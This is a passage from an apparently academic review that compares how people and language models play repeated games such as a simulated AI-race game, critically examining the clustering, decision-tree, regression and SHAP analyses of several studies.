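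Profiles of the same model can also differ between studies. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B nearly always cooperated if its partner had just cooperated, and much less often if the partner had defected. In Affonso's, it seldom cooperated in either case, but did so more often after a defection. Pal and colleagues described a single previous round of one game to the model and used nearly deterministic settings. Affonso gave the model the full history, pooled ten games and allowed more randomness in the output. To find out which of these differences reversed the result, someone would have to run both methods on the same model with the same game, wording and settings.

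## Grouping people and models by their full sequence of moves

Matching moves to named strategies works only if the right strategies are on the list, and most of the language-model records described above fit none of the listed strategies perfectly. Researchers can instead compare whole records to find similar ones. Pham and colleagues did this with the race game, analysing people and language models together. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether the two play alike.

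The human records come from Fernández Domingos and Han, who recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Pham and colleagues added 60 records from each of seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Each model played against copies of itself, so its 60 records come from only 30 races. The comparison uses the first five rounds, which every race reached. Most of these models are small and cheap, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026.

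In those five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano had the lowest average (17 per cent), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22), Claude Opus 5 (33) and GPT-5.4-nano (54). The Gemini models ranged from 73 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano looks almost the same as people if only the averages are compared.

### Eleven clusters of races

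Pham and colleagues describe each record with 15 numbers: the player's five moves, the rival's five moves, and the player's lead at the start of each round. The lead adds no information, because it is always half a step for each Unsafe move the player has made beyond the rival's total. There are therefore only 2^10, or 1,024, possible records.

Including the lead makes early moves count for more than late ones when records are compared. If the moves are coded as 0 and 1 and the lead is in steps, changing only a player's fifth move gives a squared distance of 1 from the original record, while changing only the first gives 2, because it also shifts the lead in all four later rounds.

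To group the records, Pham and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for densely packed points and can leave some points out. The documentation for hdbscan, a software library that implements it, breaks the method into five steps. With the settings used here, they are roughly these:

1. For each record, find the distance to about its sixth-nearest neighbour. If this distance is large, the record is in a sparse area, and the algorithm moves it further away from everything else. This stops a few stray records from joining two dense groups together.
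2. Connect all the records into one tree, using the shortest links that will do so.
3. Remove the links one by one, starting with the longest, so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller pieces.
4. When a piece breaks in two, treat the parts as separate groups only if each has at least 15 records. Otherwise, the larger part is still the same group and has just lost a few members.
5. Keep the groups that hold together over the widest range of distances. Any record outside these groups stays unclustered.

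This produced eleven clusters and left 98 of the 760 records (12.9 per cent) unclustered. In the largest cluster, with 138 records, both players open with Safe. In the next largest, with 124, both play Unsafe in round two. People appear in all eleven clusters, but the models are much more concentrated. Three mostly Safe clusters contain 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records, and two clusters contain all of Claude Opus 5's records and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-nano is the exception, with 52 per cent of its records unclustered.

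Claude Opus 5's two clusters probably have a simple explanation. It played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 0.1 and in almost none when the risk was high. Given its average of 33 per cent, about 20 of its records must be entirely Unsafe and about 40 entirely Safe. These are two responses to two different games, and the Unsafe rate in each race describes them completely. (Pham and colleagues say that both clusters open with mutual Safe play, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 Unsafe records.)

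The clusters also group races more than players, because the rival's moves count as much as the player's own. The same Conditionally Safe player would be placed in different clusters with different rivals. Pham and colleagues' clusters therefore mix what players experienced with how they responded, which Montero-Porras and colleagues separated.

### Can HDBSCAN find clusters that aren't there?

HDBSCAN is less likely than k-means to find groups that don't exist. von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, tested both on four simulated systems, each of which produces a single connected shape with no separate clusters. They ran each system 50 times and chose the number of k-means clusters by a vote among seven quality measures, a method common in research on brain recordings. The vote typically gave four to eight clusters, though their rule can't give fewer than four. HDBSCAN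 found one cluster in every system.

The k-means centres also fell in nearly the same places from run to run, even though the data had no clusters. This weakens one argument for the five phenotypes that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found in one-shot games. Their repeated runs agreed closely, but k-means would probably give consistent results on a continuum too.

HDBSCAN's good result may not carry over to the race game, because the simulated systems vary smoothly and race records can't. If two players each choose Unsafe at random 10 per cent of the time, then in about 35 per cent of their races (0.9^10) neither chooses Unsafe in the first five rounds, and those records are identical. A sample of 60 records would contain about 21 copies of the same point, more than the minimum cluster size of 15. A density-based algorithm could easily report these as a cluster of cautious players, although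 everyone follows the same random rule.

Pham and colleagues found that the dense clusters have mostly very low or very high Unsafe rates, while the records in between are scattered and harder to cluster. This is partly because only one possible record has no Unsafe moves by either player, but 252 have five Unsafe moves out of ten. Players with middling rates are therefore spread thinly even if their play is no more complicated than anyone else's. For this reason alone, GPT-5.4-nano, which plays Unsafe about half the time, is the model most likely to end up unclustered.

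People have almost the same average rate as GPT-5.4-nano, but at most 67 of the 340 people (under 20 per cent) are unclustered, so something besides the average rate must distinguish the two populations. People may follow more regular rules. Alternatively, some people may nearly always play Safe and others nearly always play Unsafe, in which case each person's own rate would explain the difference.

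### Four groups of people

Pham and colleagues also ran k-means on the human data alone. This analysis didn't need five complete rounds, so it could include 341 people. They described each person by five numbers: the overall Unsafe rate, the first move, and how strongly the person's choices varied with the rival's last move, with the lead and with their own last move. They then assigned each model's races to the nearest of the four human groups. Two more models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, appear only in this part. The table gives the shares to the nearest per cent, starting with the most cautious population.

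| Population | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter or reciprocator | Reciprocal catch-up | Persister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| People | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14% | 59% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 73% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
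| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The groups are not well separated. The silhouette score is between 0.24 and 0.32 whether k-means makes three, four or five groups, and the usual rule of thumb treats scores below 0.5 as weak. Pham and colleagues call the grouping noisy and exploratory. Two of the four groups hold 89 per cent of the people, and the other two have about 19 members each.

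The split into two large groups may come mostly from players' first moves. K-means needs the five descriptors on a common scale, which usually means dividing each by its standard deviation. A descriptor with only two possible values, like the first move, then has those values at least two standard deviations apart, with no players in between. The algorithm can therefore easily separate players by first move, and the group names "cautious starter" and "aggressive starter" suggest that it did.

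The Unsafe rate is one of the five descriptors, so the groups partly reflect differences in that rate by construction. Pham and colleagues would have to repeat the analysis without the rate to show that the players' reactions produce the same groups.

The models' shares need particular care because every race goes to the nearest human group, however distant, so a model that plays unlike any human would still get a human label. Also, when the rival never changes its move, we can't measure how the player responds to a change. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's races seem to be like this, so their grouping depends only on the rate and the first move. We would expect its split of two-thirds to one-third if every race with the lowest maximum risk went into one group and all the others went into the other.

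### How far the Unsafe rate goes

Pham and colleagues plot all 760 records in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar records close together. When they colour each point by the player's Unsafe rate, the map separates almost entirely into a Safe region, an Unsafe region and a mixed band between them.

The map can't show whether the regions are really distinct. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce identical t-SNE maps. For each point, t-SNE turns the squared distance d² to every other point into a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and divides each weight by their sum. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the map stays the same.

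For example, suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance doesn't change the map, but it changes the two distances to about 31.64 and 31.76. Because these are almost equal, the silhouette score drops to 0.004.

The colours still show something about which records are neighbours, although here too some of the pattern is built in. Two records that differ in only one of the player's own moves have cooperation rates only 0.2 apart, so similar records usually have similar rates. The map would show roughly the same gradient even if the order of the moves mattered a great deal.

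Grouping people by their full sequences of moves has previously separated them mainly by how much they cooperate. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* reports three clusters of players, made up of low contributors, people who roughly follow the average, and high contributors. Behaviour varied widely within each cluster, and the paper describes the clusters as general trends.

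A better way to find out how much a record reveals is to guess which population it came from. Pham and colleagues trained a small decision tree, which sorts records by a series of simple questions such as whether the player chose Unsafe in round one. They trained it on four-fifths of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. The tree was right 38.9 per cent of the time, give or take 3.3 points, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guesses among eight equally common populations. (The weighting matters, because without it someone who always guessed "human" would be right 45 per cent of the time.)

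The tree recognised 96.7 per cent of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's records and 63.3 per cent of GPT-5-nano's, and it labelled most of GPT-5-nano's other records Claude Opus 5. It recognised only 33.2 per cent of people, which Pham and colleagues report as the lowest figure for the eight populations. But these figures and the reported overall accuracy can't all come from the same test. If the tree recognised every other population at least as often as people, its overall accuracy would be at least 41 per cent, or 45 per cent with the populations weighted equally, which is higher than reported. So it isn't clear that people are the hardest to recognise.

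### A rate-only baseline for the decision tree

Pham and colleagues don't report how well the tree would do with only the Unsafe rate, but their averages are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that every move is an independent random choice at the population's average rate p. The probability of k Unsafe moves in five rounds is then C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k), where C(5, k) is the number of ways to arrange them. The best guess for a given k is the population that makes k most likely:

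| Unsafe moves in five rounds | Best guess | Probability of this count in that population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5-nano | 0.394 |
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.407 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.328 |
| 3 | People | 0.340 |
| 4 | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.403 |
| 5 | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.394 |

With eight equally common populations, the share of these guesses that are right is the sum of the last column divided by eight, 2.27/8, or about 28 per cent. (Pham and colleagues give no exact rate for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, but any value between 73 and 83 per cent gives the same result.) Just counting a player's Unsafe moves would therefore account for a large part of the tree's 38.9 per cent.

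Even this baseline is probably too low, because the tree is also given the rival's moves, and the rival always comes from the same population as the player. Counting the Unsafe moves of both players, ten in all, raises the expected accuracy to about 35 per cent.

A population's rate also varies between races. Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite played Unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 0.1 but not when it was higher, and Claude Opus 5 apparently switched completely from one move to the other. These models therefore produce more records at the extremes than the calculation assumes. Using separate rates for each risk level, where Pham and colleagues report them, brings the expected accuracy to a little under 40 per cent, about the same as the tree's.

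The order of the moves may still help to tell the populations apart. The calculation assumes that every population's true rates are known, while the tree is trained on only a few hundred records. A small tree is also poorly suited to counting because it uses one number at a time. People's moves may depend on one another in ways that the calculation ignores, and differences in rates between people could make them easier or harder to recognise. The fair comparison would be to train the same kind of tree on the counts alone and measure how much worse it does.

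### Risk preference and the clusters

The best evidence that the clusters capture more than the Unsafe rate comes from a task people did before the race. Fernández Domingos and Han asked each person to choose one of six gambles. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 with equal probability. If people's choices in the race depended mainly on how much they like risk, those who chose riskier gambles should have played Unsafe more often.

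People's choice of gamble was almost uncorrelated with their Unsafe rate (r = −0.015, p = 0.79), and the average rate was between 49 and 62 per cent for every gamble. But Pham and colleagues found that gamble choices differed across the clusters. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone by gamble and checks whether some groups have higher ranks than others, and got H = 21.95 and p = 0.001 for the 286 people in the clusters. This result would be surprising if the clusters reflected only people's Unsafe rates.

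The reported p-value of 0.001 doesn't fit a test on eleven clusters. With eleven groups, H = 21.95 gives a p of about 0.015, while 0.001 would be right for six or seven groups. The test may have excluded clusters with very few people, or the p-value may come from an earlier version of the clustering. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.015 is much weaker evidence, especially in an exploratory study that ran many tests. Cluster membership also accounts for only roughly 5 per cent of the variation in gamble ranks.

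The correlation also measures only straight-line relationships, so a near-zero value doesn't rule out other kinds. If people with very low and very high Unsafe rates both tended to choose safe gambles, the correlation could be zero even though the rate was related to the choice of gamble.

Another possible explanation is the way Fernández Domingos and Han collected their data. They added the treatment with a maximum risk of 0.1 later, and the people in it differed from the others:

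| Maximum risk | People | From South Africa | Average gamble (0 safest, 5 riskiest) | Unsafe rate after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 67 | 1.85 | 64.0% |
| 0.6 | 105 | 24 | 2.22 | 55.8% |
| 0.9 | 136 | 58 | 2.37 | 56.4% |

People in the lowest-risk treatment chose safer gambles on average and also played Unsafe more often. If the share of people from that treatment varies between clusters, the clusters will differ in gamble choices even if risk preference has no effect on play. Pham and colleagues could check this by repeating the test within each treatment. They could also group people by their Unsafe rate alone and see whether gamble choices differ as much between those groups as between the clusters.

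### Variety without types

Pham and colleagues' title says that humans are more diverse, and their data support this fairly well. People appear in every cluster, while most of the models fall into two or three. Sample size explains some of the difference. A cluster that holds 2 per cent of a population's records has about a 30 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 60, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance with a sample of 340. Drawing 60 people at a time would make the comparison fairer, but it would be unlikely to close the gap, because a small sample alone would not put 95 per cent of a varied population into three clusters.

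However, people could fill all eleven clusters even if they differed only by degree in how readily they play Unsafe and how much they copy their rivals, so a varied population doesn't have to contain distinct types.

Psychologists face a similar question about whether a diagnosis is a distinct category or part of a continuum, and use methods called taxometric analysis to answer it. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that apply these methods to autism, ADHD and language disorders. One of the methods, MAMBAC, sorts people by one measure, cuts the sample at every possible point, and compares the averages of a second measure above and below each cut. If there are two real categories, the difference tends to peak at the cut that separates them. On a continuum, the difference is usually largest at the ends.

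Five moves per person are too few for such a test, because a person's responses to the rival and to the lead would each be measured from only a few rounds. The human races lasted 9.56 rounds on average, so Pham and colleagues' clusters leave out almost half of the moves. Those later moves could instead be used to test whether a person's cluster after five rounds predicts what they do next better than their Unsafe rate does.

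## What predicts the next move

People's next moves may depend on what has just happened in the game, even if people don't fall into separate types. Short games are better suited to finding this pattern than to sorting players by type, because researchers can pool thousands of moves from hundreds of players.

### What people respond to in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before running their online race experiment. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and people's choices among the gambles to help predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the expected payoff of two companies that always play Unsafe from 27.2 points to 6.8, yet after round one, people played Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at the lower risk and 56.4 per cent at the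 higher.

They then explored what else might predict an Unsafe move, using logistic regression on 2,888 decisions made from round two onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs. This method adds up a contribution from each predictor to get the logarithm of the odds of an Unsafe move (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe). The rival's last move had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002), so the odds of playing Unsafe were e^0.607, or about 1.84, times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise have an even chance of playing Unsafe, that means a chance of about 65 per cent.

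This coefficient applies only to people who had just played Safe and had an average lead, because the regression includes interactions between the predictors. Adding the relevant coefficients gives the values for other cases. For illustration, the table uses a 50 per cent chance of Unsafe after mutual Safe play.

| Last moves (player, rival) | Chance of Unsafe at an average lead | Odds multiplied by, for each step ahead |
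|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 50% | 0.74 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 65% | 0.93 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 45% | 1.19 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 69% | 1.23 |

People were more likely to play Unsafe after a rival played it, regardless of their own last move, which had no reliable effect. People who opened with Unsafe had about 24 per cent higher odds of playing it later, but this result was only marginally significant.

The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People who were further ahead played Unsafe less, but only after both players had just played Safe (coefficient for the lead −0.296, p = 0.048). That coefficient is not significant without the control for the first move (p = 0.113), and the estimate has the opposite sign after a person's own Unsafe move. In a simpler regression that gives the lead a single effect across all situations, that effect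 is slightly positive. A company gets ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than its rival, so someone who likes playing Unsafe will tend to be in front and to keep playing Unsafe, which can hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

The rival's last move is a more reliable predictor, but the size of its effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the rival's coefficient, averaged over the player's own last move, is about 0.43, compared with 0.81 in the main regression. The coefficient for the player's own last move is strongly negative, averaging about −0.47, as if people tended to alternate. The main regression also draws on differences between pairs, so a pair that often plays Unsafe makes Unsafe moves appear to follow from earlier ones. Separate baselines remove this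 effect but probably overcorrect, because each pair contributes only about 17 moves and short sequences make players look less persistent than they are, as in the basketball studies. It therefore isn't clear whether people in the race tend to repeat their moves, alternate or do neither.

The link with the rival's last move is probably not entirely an artefact. The experiment paired people at random, so if nobody reacted to anyone, one person's moves would not predict the other's. But the coefficient may not measure only a reaction to the last round, because the last move of a rival who copies also reflects what the player did two rounds earlier. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore warn against reading their coefficients as causal effects.

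The reaction is also weak compared with everything else that affects people's choices. The regression's pseudo-R², which measures how much it improves on a prediction from the average Unsafe rate, is 0.040. The average rate alone gives the moves people made a typical probability of about 0.507, and the full regression raises this to about 0.521. Even this gain is slightly overstated because it is measured on the same decisions used to fit the regression. A stricter test would measure how much the rival's last move improves on a prediction from each person's own Unsafe rate so far.

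### Why copying could pay

To see whether such conditional play makes sense in the race, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe (open with Safe, then copy) and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (open with Unsafe, then copy). It works as follows:

1. Calculate what each strategy earns on average against each of the others, simulating 10,000 races for every pairing that involves copying.
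2. Give each of 100 imaginary players one of the strategies.
3. Repeatedly let one player compare payoffs with another. A player who earns f_B adopts the strategy of a player who earns f_A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))), where β sets how strongly payoffs matter.
4. Occasionally, with probability μ, let a player switch to a random strategy instead.
5. Work out how common each strategy is in the long run.

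When payoffs matter a lot (β = 2), the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.1, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 0.6 and Conditionally Safe at 0.9. Conditionally Safe does well at 0.9 because a company using it against an Always Unsafe one plays Safe once and then Unsafe, so it stays half a step behind and never wins the prize or faces the setback. In a nine-round race, it keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points. If it had always played Unsafe too, it would have expected 27.2 points at a maximum risk of 0.6 but only 6.8 at 0.9.

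The model therefore gives a reason why players might copy their rivals and why the level of risk might change their first move, but it is much less convincing as a description of what people did. With β = 2, according to Pham and colleagues, it predicts Unsafe rates of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent for the three risk levels, while people's rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. To get closer, Fernández Domingos and Han lowered β to 0.01 and raised μ to 0.05. With the lower β, a player adopts a strategy worth 10 more points only 52 per cent of the time, instead of almost always. A reasonable fit to three treatments, reached by adjusting two settings, is weak evidence for these particular strategies.

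The data also could not easily distinguish the strategies that dominate at 0.1 and 0.6, because Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe players both play Unsafe in every round when they meet each other or their own type.

### The same predictors for people and models

Pham and colleagues asked whether the same facts about a race predict the moves of people and language models. They first repeated the human regression and got almost identical coefficients. Then they trained a separate random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each population's moves after round one. Each forest had five inputs: the rival's last move, the player's own last move, the lead, the maximum risk and the round number.

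They used SHAP to see which inputs a forest relied on. SHAP takes the difference between each prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. The table gives each input's share of the total and two measures of how well the forest predicted decisions it hadn't seen. AUC is the chance that the forest rates a randomly chosen Unsafe decision as more likely to be Unsafe than a randomly chosen Safe one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the forest's accuracy on Unsafe decisions and its accuracy on Safe ones. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

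| Population | Rival's last move | Own last move | Lead | Maximum risk | Round | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 6% | 14% | 12% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4% | 2% | 44% | 16% | 33% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 18% | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 15% | 5% | 23% | 35% | 23% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 7% | 16% | 13% | 40% | 24% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
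| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 34% | 14% | 27% | 17% | 9% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 26% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 22% | 4% | 14% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

For people, the rival's last move is by far the most important input, but the forest barely beats chance. The importance shares add up to 100 per cent however poorly the forest predicts, so 48 per cent means nearly half of a very modest ability to predict. People's dependence on the rival is real but weak, as in the regression. The two analyses use the same human data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The 20 per cent for the round number may be partly spurious, because a tree can split an input with many values in many places and is more likely to find a chance pattern in it.

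GPT-5.4-nano has almost the same average Unsafe rate as people, but the random forest fitted to its decisions gives the rival's last move only 7 per cent of the total importance. This is weak evidence that the model ignores its rival or follows a different rule from people. The forest predicts its moves hardly better than guessing, the model's 30 baseline races contain only about 500 decisions after round one, and nobody has found a strong rule in its play.

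The forest for Claude Opus 5 has the opposite problem. It predicts perfectly, but its shares mean very little. Pham and colleagues explain why the 43 per cent share for the rival's last move is not a sign of reciprocity. As its clusters suggested, the model's choices depended almost entirely on the maximum risk. In self-play, the other copy faced the same risk and made the same move, so the maximum risk, the rival's last move and Claude's own last move all carry the same information. The forest can use any of them equally well, and it happened to split the credit 30, 43 and 26 per cent respectively. The lead gets no credit because the scores stay level when both players always make the same move.

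Claude Sonnet 5's 51 per cent deserves similar caution. Pham and colleagues see it as the one model that matches the human order of importance. But the lead's share is only 4 per cent, which suggests that neither copy often got far ahead. When both players usually make the same move, a forest can't reliably distinguish a player copying its rival's last move from one repeating its own. Playing Claude Sonnet 5 against a scripted rival that switches moves at random would separate the two.

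### Falling behind in larger races

The lead gets the largest share for GPT-5-nano, at 44 per cent, but this forest's results also need to be interpreted with care. Its AUC is 0.82, but its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.50, no better than predicting Safe every time, because GPT-5-nano so rarely plays Unsafe.

Pham and colleagues also ran self-play races with three to five companies, which show more directly how position relates to risk-taking. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 19.7 per cent of decisions when it was leading or level with the leader, 30.4 per cent when in the middle and 33.1 per cent when last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly varied with position, ranging from 83.6 per cent for leaders to 86.5 per cent for companies in last place.

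GPT-5-nano's figures fit the idea that falling behind encourages risk, but they could arise without it. Companies start level and stay level until one plays Unsafe, so all the Safe decisions in a race with no Unsafe play count as leaders' decisions. A company can be last only in a race where someone has already played Unsafe. If some races are riskier than others for any other reason, companies in last place will appear to take more risks.

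The same kind of sorting can produce the opposite pattern. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 63.2 per cent of decisions when it was leading and 50.2 per cent when it was in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that the companies that had already played Unsafe most often had simply moved to the front. To find out how a model responds to its position, researchers would have to assign the position themselves, for example by starting some companies a step behind.

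### Different responses to risk

The maximum risk is easier to study than the rival's moves or the lead because the experimenter sets it. These are the Unsafe rates for the five models that Pham and colleagues tested first, with 20 players at each risk level:

| Maximum risk | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
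| 0.6 | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.9 | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models played Unsafe less as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no steady trend. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe at similar rates at the highest risk, 53.9 and 56.7 per cent, but their rates differed by more than 40 percentage points at the lowest. An average at one risk level would therefore have predicted the rates at other levels poorly.

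Pham and colleagues found that letting each model respond to risk in its own way fitted the data far better than giving each model one fixed rate (χ² = 354.7 with 10 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰). They conclude that the models differ in how their responses change with risk, as well as in the overall level of those responses.

The test is less conclusive than its p-value implies. The software gave a convergence warning because two Gemini models always played Unsafe at the lowest risk, and logistic regression can represent a rate of exactly 100 per cent only with an infinite coefficient. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the statistic as approximate. The test also appears to have used a baseline in which risk has no effect, because it has 10 degrees of freedom. Five models at three risk levels have 15 rates, and giving each model one fixed rate leaves 10 degrees of freedom. A test of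 whether the models respond differently to risk would first allow for a response that all five share, which would leave eight.

The 2,790 decisions also come from only 150 races, and moves within a race depend on one another. If the test counted every decision as independent, it overstated the evidence. In the worst case, where moves within a race are perfectly correlated, the statistic would fall from 354.7 to about 19, with a p-value of about 0.04. The rates are better evidence that the models respond differently, because Gemini-3-Flash's fall of 46 points and GPT-5-nano's almost unchanged rate would be hard to explain by a single shared response.

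### The model's own last move

Han and colleagues found that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the next move of all five language models depended more on the model's own last move (persistence) than on its partner's (reciprocity). Reciprocity was still positive in four of the models but negative in Qwen3 235B. With its own last move held fixed, Qwen3 235B cooperated slightly more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

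This looks like the reverse of what people did in the race, but the comparison is biased towards persistence. Han and colleagues pooled the players with cooperative and selfish personas when they calculated these contrasts, which makes the players look more persistent than they are. Pooling doesn't make them look more reciprocal in the same way, because each persona met cooperative and selfish partners equally often.

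The difference between personas could explain nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's result. Its persistence exceeded its reciprocity by only 0.046 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.092). The two personas' cooperation rates differed by about 21 percentage points, and the overall rate was about 41 per cent. If every player had cooperated at random at its persona's rate, the pooled data would still have shown a persistence of about 0.045. The other models had larger margins, but some, including Qwen, also had much larger persona effects. Calculating the contrasts separately for each persona would show how much persistence remains.

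The comparison between people and language models also mixes two different games. In Heller and Tubul's prisoner's dilemma data, people in all five clusters showed some persistence, and in three it was greater than reciprocity. Nay and Vorobeychik also found that a person's own last move was the strongest predictor of the next. The race itself may therefore explain why people's own last move was unimportant there. There is no good evidence yet that people generally react to their partners while language models generally repeat their own moves.

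### Searching for the rule itself

All these analyses begin with a short list of possible predictors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a predictive rule using AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite short programs and keeps those that score well. Each program uses the moves and payoffs so far to give a probability for each possible next move. Programs scored well if they predicted play accurately and were simple.

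Each game was 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 scripted opponents. Seven opponents followed fixed rules, such as usually playing whatever would have beaten their own last move, and eight looked for patterns in the player's moves. The human data come from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul and contain 129,087 choices by 411 people. Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices from each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B.

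The programs were tested on games that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the moves the model actually made a typical probability of 0.491, compared with 1/3 for random guessing. For people and all four language models, the best programs predicted play better than an established type of model from behavioural economics. They also matched a neural network on the human data and beat it on the data from both Gemini models and GPT-5.1. These comparisons are more informative than the one with random guessing, because a program could beat random guessing just by giving a higher probability to each player's most common move.

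The programs had a common structure. Each learned how well the player's own moves had paid off, forecast the opponent's next move and leaned towards the reply that would beat it. They differed mainly in how they made the forecast:

- The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B tracked only how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers.
- The programs for the two Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, which takes nine.
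- The program for GPT-5.1 tracked what followed each pair of moves, which takes 27.

The game scores support this difference. Gemini and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, and their lead was largest against two of the more complex fixed opponents, against which people did little better than chance.

Still, Wang and colleagues don't claim that the programs describe what happens inside a person or a model. They also fitted one set of numbers to all 411 people. If different people notice different patterns, the program that best describes them together may be simpler than the rule any one of them follows. This is less of a problem for a language model's program, because all of the model's games come from one system.

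One of their tests would work well in social dilemmas. They took the program found for people, refitted its parameters to a language model's games, and checked how well it predicted the model's moves. It did worse than the program found for that model, and the models' programs did worse than the human program at predicting people. The programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. The test compares rules without first sorting players into types, and it could detect a difference between two populations with the same average cooperation rate.

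The programs themselves are unlikely to transfer from rock-paper-scissors to the prisoner's dilemma. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so players gain by predicting their opponents and have no reason to build trust. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to either move. A program that forecast the partner's next move and played the best reply would therefore always defect, however good its forecast. To predict cooperation, it would also have to represent how the current move affects the partner's later ones. Finding such a program would probably require games of far more than ten rounds, with partners who sometimes change their behaviour.

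## Matching the human average and matching the human spread

Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants because simulated experiments are quicker and cheaper. A model that cooperates as often as people do on average might be useful for this. But people differ, and a simulation without those differences could give the wrong result whenever the result depends on them.

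### A close match to human averages

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can reproduce human cooperation. The researchers repeated the games-festival experiment of Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues with three small open-weight models. Each model played each of the 121 one-shot games 20 times, and the researchers compared its cooperation rate in each game with the human rate. The table also includes Nash equilibrium predictions.

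| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Mean squared difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.402 | 0.89 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.568 | 0.79 | 0.065 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.70 | 0.091 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.78 | 0.096 |

Llama predicted human cooperation much better than equilibrium theory did, even without personas. Its predictions were still far from exact, with a mean squared difference of 0.031, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game. Chance could account for up to about half of the squared difference, since each model rate comes from only 20 runs and each human rate from about 69 choices.

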